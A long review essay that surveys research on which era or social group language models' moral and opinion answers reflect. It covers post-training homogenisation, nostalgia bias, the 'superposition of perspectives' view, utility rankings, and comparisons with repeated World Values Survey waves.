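Grief-Albert and colleagues note that their survey answers date from 2019, while the models' text runs to 2024 or 2025, and that it is unclear whether models simulate one era or a blend. A shift in public opinion could therefore explain some of the error in the models both before and after post-training. Comparing the two versions is more informative because they share the same pretraining. The post-trained models simulated respondents poorly because their replies were too similar, and they exaggerated the differences between demographic groups about twofold. More uniform answers can look more modern than the public's simply because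 the older minority view is missing.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how far a modest majority among the examples can shift a model's answers by controlling whose opinions the examples contained. They took questions on which two groups of Americans, divided by party, education or religion, had different majority answers. They built 11 sets of examples in which the first group's share ran from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points, and post-trained three base models on each set. Their agreement score is the number of the model's answers that match the first group's majority, divided by the number that match either group's.

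If a model only reproduced its examples, a 70% share would give a score of about 0.7. All five training procedures produced scores further from 0.5 than the share. On questions the examples did not cover, the answers moved in the same direction but by less. The imbalance shrank when the models reasoned before answering. If the same happens with moral norms, an assistant could answer with a newer norm nearly every time because most raters favour it. However, the experiment varied the groups but not the date.

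### A later date or a different group

Opinions that look recent may be those of a particular group. Santurkar and colleagues found that human feedback moved models towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans, and that all the models represented people over 65 poorly. Liu, Maturi and colleagues (2024), in *The Generation Gap*, compared models with age groups in the World Values Survey and found that the models generally leaned towards the values of younger people, especially when compared with respondents in the United States. The lean varied by subject, and naming an age group in the prompt did not reliably close the gap between the models and that group.

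The Gallup figures on same-sex relations show how this can mislead. A model that gave 81% acceptance would be above the American public's rate in every year from 2001 to 2026, and a researcher might conclude that it anticipated the norms of the 2030s. But it would also exactly match the rate among Democrats in May 2026.

Telling the two explanations apart requires surveys broken down by both group and year. The figures in this invented example are the percentages who approve.

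| Question | All adults, 2000 | All adults, 2020 | Under-35s, 2000 | Under-35s, 2020 | The model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| 2 | 70% | 50% | 80% | 65% | 80% |

The model's answer to question 1 matches that of all adults in 2020, but its answer to question 2 does not. The only column that fits both answers is that of under-35s in 2000, so the model's views are twenty years behind and reflect one age group rather than all adults. Question 2 is useful because public opinion moved away from the position that young people favoured. On many moral questions the public moves towards the young, which makes it hard to tell whether a model matches young people of the past or the public today.

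Researchers could also vary the models, taking base models that differ only in when their text ends, post-training each one separately on the opinions of younger and of older raters, and asking them all the same questions. Differences between end dates under the same raters would be an effect of date, and differences between rater groups at the same end date would be an effect of group. Liu, Xu and colleagues supply one half of this design. Surveys can supply the other measurements, and *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on answers broken down by group could predict the answers of groups and survey waves missing from their training. That study concerns prediction, so it would not replace asking a model for its own judgement.

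Young people may hold a view because they are young or because of when they were born. If birth year matters more, they will keep the view as they age, and the wider public will gradually come to share it. A model that matches their view would then be ahead of the public. If people tend to drop the view in middle age, the same model is merely unrepresentative. Researchers cannot tell from a single survey which explanation is right, because respondents of the same age were also born at about the same time.

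### Nostalgia and neophilia

Some researchers argue that models lean the other way, towards older material. Zhu and colleagues call this *nostalgia bias*, and they call too much emphasis on novelty and future trends *neophilia bias*. They measured these tendencies in two ways, neither of which involved moral judgements.

One measure was how well a model predicts the words of dated texts. They calculated bits per character, which is the model's total penalty for the words it failed to expect, divided by the length of the text:

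BPC(T) = −Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) / length(T)

A lower figure means better prediction. For texts written before a model's release, a figure that rises as the texts get newer means the model predicts older text better, which counts as nostalgia. A falling figure counts as neophilia. Models showed more nostalgia on BBC news than on Wikipedia, where the figure barely changed with the age of the text. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to Wikipedia's historical content, which changes little even when the article is new.

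The other measure was accuracy on forecasting questions, such as what President Biden's approval rating would be on a certain day. For 30 models, the researchers compared questions that closed in the 20 months before a model's release with those from three earlier periods, the oldest 60 to 80 months before release. Nostalgia was the most common result, followed by no significant difference, and neophilia was rare. They conclude that models' understanding of events "lingers around 2015".

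A model can be most accurate about the events of 2015 while its answers about them reflect later norms. Articles written in the years since provide both information about those events and opinions about them. The forecasting result is therefore evidence about which period a model is most accurate on, and only an indirect warning about its default moral answers.

*Dated Data* (2024) gives a more direct reason for caution because it concerns the text itself. It found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the first RedPajama collection were versions from before 2023, and that a model trained on the collection best predicted the versions from mid-2019. Van Adrichem and colleagues list estimated dates produced by the same method for 13 base models. All were earlier than the true end of the training text, by 2.7 years on average.

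Wikipedia articles are again mostly factual, and a model's verb tenses pointed to a much later date than this method did. But if moral attitudes follow the training text in the same way, "the present" in this view means a few years before the training data ends. That would make little difference for attitudes toward interracial marriage. It could matter for same-sex relations, on which American opinion changed direction after 2022.

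## The view that a model holds many outlooks and the prompt selects one

According to a third view, pretraining leaves a model with many outlooks, and the prompt determines which one appears. On both the averaging view and the view that a model reflects the present, a model has one default outlook. A question that names no date, place or speaker is still a prompt, so on the third view the default answer comes from whichever outlook such a question brings out.

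Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, argue for treating a model as a "superposition of perspectives" rather than as an individual with its own personality and values. They borrow the term "superposition" from quantum mechanics, in which a particle can be in several states at once until a measurement leaves it in one. They define a perspective as a context from which the model has to simulate some behaviour, and each perspective brings particular values, traits and knowledge. They also argue that any use of a model induces some perspective, since even the choice of language affects the cultural values in its answers.

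The essay *Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous author janus, describes a language model as a simulator that can produce many characters without being any of them. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares a chatbot to a role-player whose character depends on the conversation. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) treats both as versions of one proposal, in which a model learns many possible personas during pretraining and takes one on in conversation.

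Kovač and colleagues treat a perspective as broader than a character, since even a log file written by an automatic process has a perspective. A period is also broader than a character. A model asked for the outlook of 1925 might answer like a bishop or like a trade unionist, and either answer would fit the period.

### Why prediction rewards keeping outlooks apart

A weighted average of the eras is the best prediction only when the text contains no clues to its date. When it does contain clues, training favors a model that predicts differently for each era. Suppose half the passages on divorce come from an era in which 20% of writers go on to approve of it, and half from an era in which 80% do. A model that always predicts a 50% chance of approval has an average penalty of 1 bit per passage (using base-2 logarithms). If the spelling shows the era and the model predicts 20% or 80% accordingly,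 the average penalty falls to 0.72 bits.

In the notation of the averaging argument, where q(y) is the weighted average across eras, the general formula for this saving is

Σₑ wₑ Σ_y pₑ(y) log₂ [pₑ(y) / q(y)]

The saving is zero only when text from every era is alike, and it is largest for questions on which the eras differed most. A less reliable hint saves less. In the divorce example, a hint that points to the right era nine times in ten saves 0.17 bits, compared with 0.28 for one that is always right. Hints also accumulate over a document, so a model predicts better if it stays with one outlook once the text has revealed it.

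However, the procedure rewards any grouping of writers that improves prediction, not only grouping by era. In 1850 abolitionists and slaveholders wrote about slavery in opposite ways, so on that subject a model gains more from recognising the writer's side than the decade. The outlooks it learns to separate may therefore follow church, party or region more closely than period. The calculation also assumes that a model uses its hints well, but the models that Saha and colleagues tested often predicted opinion no better when the prompt stated the year.

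### Contexts that should not matter

Kovač and colleagues tested their view with three questionnaires that psychologists designed for people. One scores ten personal values, such as benevolence, tradition and power. Another scores six dimensions on which national cultures differ, such as individualism and the acceptance of unequal power. The third scores five personality traits. They asked each question separately, so that no answer could influence the next, and repeated each questionnaire with 50 different orderings of the answer options.

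The main experiment tested the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, in contexts unrelated to values. In some runs, the question followed a short conversation about chess, grammar, history, a poem or a joke. In others, it appeared as a chat message, a configuration file, or code in Python, C++ or LaTeX. In a third set, it followed the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article on a music genre. The conversation topic and the text format each shifted the scores on all ten personal values and all six cultural dimensions by more than chance. The music paragraphs shifted nine of the ten values and four of the six dimensions.

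Kovač and colleagues compared the shifts with changes in people using Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. The largest human change in the studies they drew on was 0.53, which appeared both over eight years of early adulthood and when young people read a text intended to make them more benevolent. The largest change in GPT-3.5's scores was 5.86, for the value of power, when the questions changed from chat messages to C++ code.

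These figures exaggerate the contrast. In the human studies the standard deviation measures how much people differ, whereas for GPT-3.5 it measures how much the score varies with the order of the answer options. A shift of half a point gives a d of 0.5 if the standard deviation is one point, and a d of 5 if it is a tenth of a point. Kovač and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy between people and orderings is imperfect but consider it sound.

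Another of their measures does not have this problem. It correlates the importance a person or model gives to the ten values before a change with the importance they give to them afterward. A correlation of 1 means the priorities stayed the same, and 0 means the two sets of priorities are unrelated.

| What changed | Correlation of priorities |
| --- | --- |
| People, from age 20 to 28 | 0.59 |
| Swedish soldiers, after six months in Afghanistan | 0.75 |
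| GPT-3.5, from a chat message to a configuration file | 0.86 |
| GPT-3.5, from a paragraph on gospel to one on heavy metal | 0.77 |
| GPT-3.5, from a conversation about chess to one about a joke | 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5, from a chat message to C++ code | 0.05 |

The size of the effect depended on the context. The gospel and heavy metal paragraphs produced the largest change of any pair of music genres, but it was no larger than the change in the soldiers. The C++ format erased almost all of the original priorities.

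The result is also old and comes from a single model. Kovač and colleagues compared how much six models' scores shifted when the text format changed. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 had the largest average shift, with a d of 1.4, while OpenAssistant, an open model, had 0.38. On steadiness of priorities, all six models averaged between 0.13 and 0.49, so none was as steady as the young adults.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) ran a similar test on newer models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They asked 180 questions from international surveys and changed only the presentation, listing the options in ascending or descending order and asking for either the option's number or its text. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the answers of 15 countries, which was 0.114 on a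 scale from 0 to 1. The same study could therefore place a model near Germany or near Japan, depending on the format of its questions.

### Telling a selected outlook from noise

The superposition view predicts shifts like these, but a model that has no distinct outlooks and simply gives unsteady answers could also produce them. If a prompt selects an outlook, a reader should be able to predict the direction of the shift from the prompt. It is hard to say which outlook the C++ format would select, since C++ files seldom express opinions about benevolence. The shift should also hold across questions. If the words "in 1925" make a model more disapproving of divorce but leave its answers on contraception and married women's work at present-day levels, the prompt has changed one answer without selecting the outlook of 1925.

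Predictability is easiest to test when the researcher chooses the outlook. In their other main experiment, Kovač and colleagues told 16 models which values to put first, using four methods. The instruction either told the model it was a person with those values ("You are a person attributing extremely more importance to high individualism") or introduced the answers as that person's, and it appeared in either the system prompt or the user's message. They rescaled the results for each value to run from 0 to 1, then scored each model by subtracting its average on the other values from its average on the chosen ones. The highest score was 0.68, by the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 on the personal values questionnaire. The highest scores on the other two questionnaires were 0.40 for personality and about 0.27 for cultural values. No method worked best throughout, and several models scored close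 to zero.

Post-training appears to affect a model's ability to change outlook on request. Meta's 65-billion-parameter Llama, a base model, scored at most 0.11 on any questionnaire, while a version that the company Upstage fine-tuned to follow instructions reached 0.52 on personal values. The ability may therefore come as much from practice in following requests as from the variety of the pretraining text. A base model might need a different kind of cue, such as the opening lines of a text by someone with the chosen values.

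A prompt that names the desired values nearly supplies the answers. In a smaller experiment, the prompt named only a character from *The Lord of the Rings*. As the villain Sauron, GPT-3.5 scored high on power and achievement and low on benevolence, and as the wizard Gandalf it did the reverse. As the pleasure-loving hobbit Pippin, it scored high on hedonism. Naming a character is closer to naming a period, because the model has to supply the values itself, but the researchers ran the questionnaire only once for each character.

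Persona prompts can also produce very consistent shifts. *Stable Personas* (2026) reports experiments in which models were told to play people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD. The assigned level accounted for about 90% of the variation in the scores, and differences between repeated conversations accounted for about 7%. But a model can express a persona consistently without accurately representing the people it is supposed to simulate, as *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) explains.

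Prompts that name a country are much less effective. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), models' answers for different countries lay close together, near the middle of the scale on almost every dimension. Khan and colleagues told five models to answer as people from 15 countries would. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the people of different countries were from one another. Using software to optimise the prompt with examples of real answers reduced the ratio to 1.94, so one country's real answers were still closer to another's than the models' answers were.

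*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) takes a similar view of language, proposing that changing the prompt's language rearranges the statistics of a model's answers and does not give access to a stable cultural framework. It uses "multi-cultural superposition" to mean a blend of contradictory tendencies, which is closer to the averaging view than to what Kovač and colleagues mean by superposition.

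Khan and colleagues also show why it is hard to judge whether an outlook holds across questions. They grouped countries by their scores on six cultural dimensions, then tried to recover the groups from only one or two. They did little better than chance, both with the models' answers and with the human data. A real culture's answers do not all go together, so an outlook selected by a prompt should show only the links between answers that exist among people.

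There is some evidence that a model's values are linked, so that changing some also changes others. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, rewrote World Values Survey questions as practical dilemmas and gave them to three open models. They then altered the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text, to move their answers along either the traditional–secular or the survival–self-expression dimension. The answers also moved along the other dimension, mirroring the correlation in the human data, though how far they could be moved varied considerably. The study targeted cultures, but researchers could test a dated prompt in the same way, by checking whether attitudes that changed together in history also change together in the model.

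### Evidence for a stable core

Some researchers think that large models do have values of their own. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and required them to choose one. They then looked for a single ranking that would explain the choices. Each outcome *x* receives an average utility μₓ, a number for how strongly the model favours it, and a variance σₓ², and the probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

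P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μ_y) / √(σₓ² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a larger difference in utility into a probability closer to 1. The larger the model, the better such a ranking predicted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, in which the model chose *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*. Random choices would form a cycle in a quarter of triples.

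Larger models' rankings were also more alike, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping pretraining data. If they are right, training on much of the same text tends to produce one shared set of values, and the prompt has fewer outlooks to select from than the superposition view implies.

Later work supports part of this finding. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings to the choices of seven recent models. The rankings predicted choices left out of the fitting with an average accuracy of 94%, although the paper's title refers to a gap between such preferences and behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) used choices that models made on real tasks and again found that more capable models chose more coherently.

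Khan and colleagues question a result from Mazeika and colleagues, who calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would exchange about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparisons between countries on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, and GPT-4o answered "no preference" every time. When they removed the midpoint, it favoured some countries again. The experiment shows that a forced choice can create the appearance of a firm preference. It does not prove that the model values all lives equally, because post-training may have taught it to choose the neutral answer whenever one is available. Mazeika and colleagues also say that the model may deny such a preference if asked outright. The experiment covered one model and one topic, so it does not explain the low rate of cycles.

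Ajayi and colleagues tested coherence more strictly. They took 100 of the outcomes and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, which people and another model checked. A model that chooses an outcome over some alternative should choose a stronger version of it at least as often. The researchers compared all seven versions with 30 fixed alternatives and counted how often the rate of choosing the outcome never fell as the outcome got stronger. This happened 41% of the time for GPT-5.4 without step-by-step reasoning and 59% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4-Mini scored higher, at 54% and 74%, so coherence did not simply increase with size. As Ajayi and colleagues point out, a single small dip is enough to fail this test, so a failure may reflect noise around a real preference. Even so, the results suggest that a ranking can fit one list of outcomes well and still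 poorly predict the model's choices when the outcomes change slightly.

Multi-step dilemmas give mixed evidence. In *The Staircase of Ethics*, Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 3,302 dilemmas, each with five steps of increasing severity, and classified every option by the moral value behind it. Options that express care did better than chance at every step in every model, and most models kept roughly the same order of values. But Wu and colleagues conclude that models have no stable moral principles. One of their reasons is a supposed cycle in which care beats sanctity, sanctity beats fairness, and care and fairness are about equal. Fairness would have to beat care to complete the cycle, and in DeepSeek-V3, care won 52% of its contests with fairness. They also report that all models kept the direction of their preferences, yet give an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku went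 from slightly favouring sanctity to slightly avoiding it.

The study's design may have made the model's answers more consistent, because the prompt at each step included the earlier steps and the model's previous choices. On the superposition view, those choices would help select the outlook for the next answer. When the researchers presented each step alone, the model's choices were less coherent across steps.

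### What consistency search finds in base models

The evidence for stable values so far comes mostly from post-trained models, but Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, looked for moral judgements in four base models. Their method uses no human-supplied answers. It starts with a few random true-or-false labels on a set of moral claims, such as "it is polite to quit a job without notice". It then repeatedly changes labels, keeping changes that avoid contradictions and make each label easier for the model to predict from the others.

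For every model, the resulting labels matched the human ones on at least 81% of 2,024 claims from Norm Bank, a collection of crowdsourced moral judgements. When asked directly for a verdict, the smallest Llama model did little better than chance, and the largest reached about 75%. Pretraining therefore leaves a model with a consistent set of judgements close to those of present-day crowdworkers, even when direct questions do not reveal it.

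This result supports a stable core only in part. The method searches for consistency, so a consistent result is expected. The agreement with human judgements is more informative, but people in different periods would have judged many of the claims the same way. People in 1900 would have thought it wrong to feed a neighbour's dog expired meat too, an example from another of the test sets. A model might also contain a second consistent set of judgements that a Victorian would recognise, but the search would not return it if the modern set scored higher.

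Another part of the study, on whether people of 213 identities have or should have various human rights, comes closer to questions on which eras disagree. The base models made errors in about 12% of cases, and the consistency search reduced this to 4%. The search helped least with religion, sexual orientation and gender identity. Attitudes to same-sex relations have changed quickly, and conflicting text from different years might make questions about them harder to label consistently, though the study did not test this.

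### The assistant as one outlook among many

Most people use a model after post-training, when it answers as an assistant with a recognisable persona. Ajayi and colleagues review research which suggests that such personas are not superficial, because they correspond to stable internal representations that connect different parts of a model's behaviour. Developers also measure the assistant's preferences. According to *AI Revealed Preferences*, the reports Anthropic published with Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos covered five dimensions of the tasks a model favours: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency. These dimensions describe how the assistant approaches its work and would give little evidence of which era its attitudes to marriage or punishment come from.

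In one version of the superposition view, as Ajayi and colleagues summarise it, a model has "no evaluative core" and is made up of billions of possible characters. An assistant whose values stayed the same in chat, in code and over long conversations would be strong evidence against this version. It would not count against the weaker claim that the other outlooks are still in the model and that a suitable prompt can bring them out.

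For the political analysis in *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 simulate the choices of more than 30 American politicians and party averages. The simulated rankings ranged from the political left to the right, while the models' default rankings were close together. One model could therefore produce many rankings, and a prompt that assigned no role produced one of them.

Defenders of a stable core can reply that Llama 3.3 was predicting what politicians would choose, whereas its default ranking was its own judgement. On the superposition view, both are predictions, because the assistant is also a character whose words the model predicts. The choices alone don't show which view is right. It would help to know whether the default affects the other roles, for example whether a simulated conservative always drifts towards the assistant's opinions, and whether the assistant's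 opinions drift as easily towards those of a role it has just played.

If a model weights the outlooks of different eras, it could have a firm default and still hold hidden alternatives. Suppose a base model gives an older outlook a weight of 40% on some question, and post-training reduces this to 2%. If a user then adds a phrase that is 50 times as common in older text as in modern text, the weight rises to 97% in the base model but only to about half in the assistant. The assistant would seem to have firm modern values under most prompts, though a stronger cue could still bring out the older outlook. Real assistants need not follow this arithmetic, but it shows why a prompt's failure to bring out an outlook is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

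Nearly all of this evidence comes from prompts that vary the persona, the place or the format. Few experiments vary the period, apart from tests that name a year, such as those by Daryani and colleagues, and tests of whether models can write in older voices. Success with personas may not carry over to periods. Modern writers have often described Sauron's values outright, and clinicians have described ADHD in detail, but a model answering as an ordinary person of 1925 has to rely on the little text that survives from people of that time, or on later writers who describe and judge the period.

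## What repeated opinion surveys show

To test whether a model has learned what people thought in a particular year, a researcher needs a record of opinions from that year. The best records are surveys that repeat a question in the same country years later. The World Values Survey has run seven waves since 1981, and the latest included more than 1,000 people in each of 66 countries and territories. The International Social Survey Programme covers one topic a year, such as religion or family life, and repeats each one about once a decade.

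Three recent studies compare models with these surveys. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) used 75 questions shared by the last three waves of the World Values Survey to find which wave a model's answers match best. The other two studies, by Daryani and colleagues and by Saha and colleagues, also named years in their prompts to see whether a model's predictions follow a country's opinions as they change.

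### How far apart two sets of answers are

A survey gives a percentage for each possible answer, and a model can do the same, so researchers need a way to measure how far apart two sets of percentages are. Adding up the differences for each answer is inadequate because it ignores how close the answers are to each other. If a tenth of the public moves from "very bad" to "fairly bad", opinion has changed less than if the same people move to "very good", but the total is the same in both cases.

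The Wasserstein distance takes the order of the options into account. If respondents stood in a row of boxes, one for each answer, the distance would be the smallest total number of steps between neighbouring boxes needed to turn one arrangement into the other, divided by the largest number that could ever be needed. Bangladeshis' answers about army rule illustrate the calculation, with all figures per 100 respondents.

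| Answer | 1996 | 2018 | Running total, 1996 | Running total, 2018 | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very good | 1.0 | 13.1 | 1.0 | 13.1 | 12.1 |
| Fairly good | 5.8 | 25.9 | 6.8 | 39.0 | 32.2 |
| Fairly bad | 23.1 | 22.2 | 29.9 | 61.2 | 31.3 |
| Very bad | 70.1 | 38.9 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Each gap is the number of people, out of 100, who must cross the boundary below that row. To get from the 1996 answers to those of 2018, 12.1 people must move into "very good", 32.2 must move from the "bad" half to the "good" half, and 31.3 must move out of "very bad", for a total of 75.6 steps. Moving all 100 people from one end of the scale to the other would take 300 steps, so the distance is 75.6/300, or about 0.25.

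For K evenly spaced answers the formula is

W(p, q) = Σⱼ |Fₚ(j) − F_q(j)| / (K − 1)

where Fₚ(j) is the share of the first group that chose answer *j* or any answer before it, F_q(j) is the same share for the second group, and the sum runs over the K − 1 boundaries. The result is 0 for identical lists and 1 for two publics that sit unanimously at opposite ends. Liu and colleagues subtract the distance from 1 and average over questions, which gives the score that Santurkar and colleagues used.

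Saha and colleagues use the distance itself to measure both models' errors and changes in public opinion. Their benchmark has 10,360 pairs from 72 countries. Each pair contains the answers to one question in one country from an older and a newer survey.

| Change in opinion between the two surveys | Distance | Pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable | up to 0.03 | 2,607 |
| Moderate | 0.03 to 0.10 | 5,535 |
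| Strong | 0.10 to 0.20 | 1,828 |
| Very strong | 0.20 or more | 390 |

The lowest threshold allows for sampling error. Two samples of 500 people from an unchanged public would typically differ by 0.016, and by more than 0.034 about one time in twenty. The most common answer can change even in a stable pair. Between 1987 and 1992, the most common American answer about conflict between the unemployed and people with jobs went from "not very strong" to "strong", but the distance was only 0.024.

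The Wasserstein distance also distinguishes a divided public from a moderate one. A public split evenly between 2 and 9 on a ten-point scale and one split evenly between 5 and 6 are 0.33 apart, although their averages are the same. Daryani and colleagues instead average the answers to ten questions, on subjects such as abortion, God and national pride, and measure straight-line distances on their map of values, where the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre. Their results therefore cannot show whether a model predicts a public divided between an old and a new outlook or one that holds views in between.

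### What the prompts ask for

In all three studies, the model writes out a percentage for each answer. The researchers chose this over asking a question many times and counting the replies because, in earlier comparisons, stated percentages had come closer to real survey results. The percentages are meant to describe other people's answers. Daryani and colleagues told the models to "estimate the distribution of answers across that population". Liu and colleagues named no country or year in their prompt and asked for a distribution based on the model's "understanding of how humans may respond".

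The results therefore show which period a model's picture of public opinion matches, but none of the three studies tests which period the model's own judgments match. Liu and colleagues ran a small test of whether models contradict themselves, using four questions about women and men, four about God and the afterlife, and two about democracy. Only GPT-3.5 contradicted itself, on religion and on democracy. The study did not compare these answers with the survey waves.

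A verdict would also be harder to match to a period than a prediction, because post-training tends to make a model's answers more uniform than those of any real public. If public acceptance of divorce rose from 50% to 70% over three survey waves, an assistant that accepts divorce in 99 of 100 replies would be closest to the last wave only because that wave is the most accepting.

### Which survey the undated answers match

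Liu and colleagues report the clearest evidence that language models lean towards present-day values. They found that their models' answers matched the 2017–2022 survey wave more closely than the 2005–2009 and 2010–2014 waves. They suggest that this is because people living today supply the feedback for post-training, and because the internet holds more text from recent years.

However, they tested only some of the countries. For each model, they kept a country if the model's answers and the average answer of all countries matched the country's latest survey to within 0.02 of each other. They left out three of the eight models because each had fewer than five such countries. The other five models had between five and eight each. For GPT-5 these were Argentina, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Uruguay. For DeepSeek-R1 they were Australia, Germany, Hong Kong, Japan, the Netherlands,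 New Zealand and the United States.

The filter can leave out a country that a model fits better than one it keeps. GPT-5 scored 0.905 on Chile, which the filter left out, and 0.866 on South Korea, which it kept. But the filter uses results from the latest wave to choose the countries in which that wave is then compared with older ones. DeepSeek-R1, like most of the models, fitted most countries worse than the average answer did, so a country was more likely to pass if the model had done unusually well on that country's latest survey. Part of that success may be luck, which would not carry over to the same country's earlier surveys. Repeating the analysis with countries chosen by their fit to the oldest wave would show how much the filter matters.

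Daryani and colleagues included the 40 countries with at least three surveys between 1999 and 2023, regardless of how well the models fitted them. In one version of the prompt, which named the country but no year, each model's position on the map was on average closest to the latest wave. The margin was tiny for Claude Opus 4.8, which was 0.180 units from the latest wave and 0.184 from the one before. Gemini 3.6 Flash had a wider margin, at 0.155 against 0.186.

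Counting countries one by one gives a different result, which has to be compared with chance. Of the 36 countries whose values had clearly moved, 22 have three surveys and 14 have four. If the model's closest match were random, it would be the latest survey a third of the time in the first group and a quarter of the time in the second, or in about 11 countries (22/3 + 14/4). The average lag would be about 8 years.

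| | Countries nearest the latest survey (of 36) | Average lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13 | 7.0 years |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.0 years |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 21 | 4.7 years |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 20 | 4.5 years |
| A survey picked at random | about 11 | about 8 years |

Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash are well above the random figure, so their picture of these countries leans towards the most recent survey. Claude Opus 4.8 is not clearly above it, because the 95% confidence interval for its lag, 4.9 to 9.3 years, includes the lag of a random choice. Its apparent seven-year lag may mean little more than that the method could not tell one survey from the next.

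The same correction applies to the headline figure in Saha and colleagues, that undated predictions came closest to the newest survey in only 46–48% of cases. Just over half of the questions have only two surveys, so a random choice would pick the newer one half the time. The rest have three or more, and a random choice would pick the newest 31% of the time. The overall chance rate is therefore about 41%, and the models did better than that by five to seven percentage points.

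Saha and colleagues compared Llama 3.3 with repeated opinion surveys. With two surveys, the model matched the newer one in 54.6% of cases, against 50% by chance. With three or more, it matched the newest in 36.3%, against 30.9% by chance. Llama 3.3 therefore leans only slightly towards the newest survey.

An up-to-date but inaccurate model would also show roughly this slight lean. Suppose a model's predictions are centred on the newest survey, but each one misses by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.08, either towards the older survey's answers or away from them. If opinion moved by 0.06 between the two surveys, a prediction will land nearer the older one whenever it misses by more than 0.03 in that direction. This happens about 35% of the time, even though the model has no lag. These numbers are realistic, since Llama 3.3's typical distance from the nearest survey was 0.079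 where two surveys were available, and opinion moved by between 0.03 and 0.10 in more than half of the benchmark's pairs.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Liu and colleagues conclude that models are closest to contemporary opinion, while Saha and colleagues stress that more than half of undated predictions resemble an earlier year. These results differ partly because the first is an average and the second is a count. Suppose a model is 0.01 units closer to the old survey in three countries and 0.10 units closer to the new one in two. The model is closer to the new survey on average, even though it is closer to the old one in most countries. Daryani and colleagues found both patterns in the same data.

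The studies also differed in how likely an older survey was to be the best match. Liu and colleagues compared three waves going back to 2005, whereas Saha and colleagues used surveys going back to 1985. Liu and colleagues also selected countries by their latest survey. Saha and colleagues accepted a close match with any year, so a prediction that fitted 1990 well was as likely to be kept as one that fitted 2020.

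Some of the models' lean toward recent surveys may come from which social group's values they reflect. When the prompt named no country, each model gave one general answer for humanity. In the study by Daryani and colleagues, a similar prompt about "a population of adults" produced positions close to those the same models predicted for Argentina and Uruguay and, in three of the four models, for the United States. If such an answer is more liberal than most publics, it will match the latest survey wave in any country that has grown more liberal, regardless of when the text the model learned it from was written.

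The date of the newest survey also varies by question. In the International Social Survey Programme data, the newest survey on national identity is from 2013, on work from 2015 and on the role of government from 2016. The World Values Survey has not yet released an eighth wave. A model tested in 2026 that perfectly matched opinion in 2025 would have no survey from that year to be compared with. If opinion had kept moving in the same direction, its answers would be closest to the newest available survey, and so would those of a model several years out of date.

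### Naming the year in the prompt

A stronger test is to change the year in the prompt and see whether the prediction changes as opinion did. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, by Daryani and colleagues, compares prompts with no country or year, with only a country, and with both. Without a country, the models' positions lay 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's latest survey. Naming the country reduced the distance to between 0.15 and 0.24. Adding the year of the latest survey changed it by less than 0.01 in every model.

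This comparison of place with time is unfair. An undated question about Brazil already implies the recent past, so naming the year of the latest survey adds little information, as Daryani and colleagues acknowledge. A more informative test would name an earlier year and measure the distance to that year's survey, but they do not report this distance. They use earlier surveys only to check how far, and in what direction, a model moves a country between dates.

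Naming the year also had less room to improve the predictions than naming the country. Without a year in the prompt, the models' positions were 0.16 to 0.23 units from the latest survey and 0.23 to 0.32 units from the survey two rounds earlier. If naming the earlier year had made the older predictions as accurate as the recent ones, the error would have fallen by 0.05 to 0.09 units, roughly a fifth of the reduction from naming the country. The contrast in the title therefore arises partly because countries differ more from each other than most of them changed in twenty years.

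The results on movement are better evidence that the models handle time poorly. Ten countries, including Canada, Germany and Thailand, moved in a fairly straight line across the map. In these countries, Claude Opus 4.8 typically reproduced 45% of the real movement, Gemini 3.6 Flash 56%, GPT-5.5 58% and Qwen3.6-Plus 68%. In the four countries that had barely changed, all four models predicted more movement than the surveys recorded. Four countries provide only a hint, but Saha and colleagues found the same error on a larger scale. Their models predicted a noticeable change in 30–36% of the pairs where opinion was stable.

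The models usually got the direction of change right. In 83–92% of the 36 countries, the angle between predicted and real movement was less than 90 degrees. But most of the countries had moved the same way, so a model could get the direction right by making every country more liberal with each later date.

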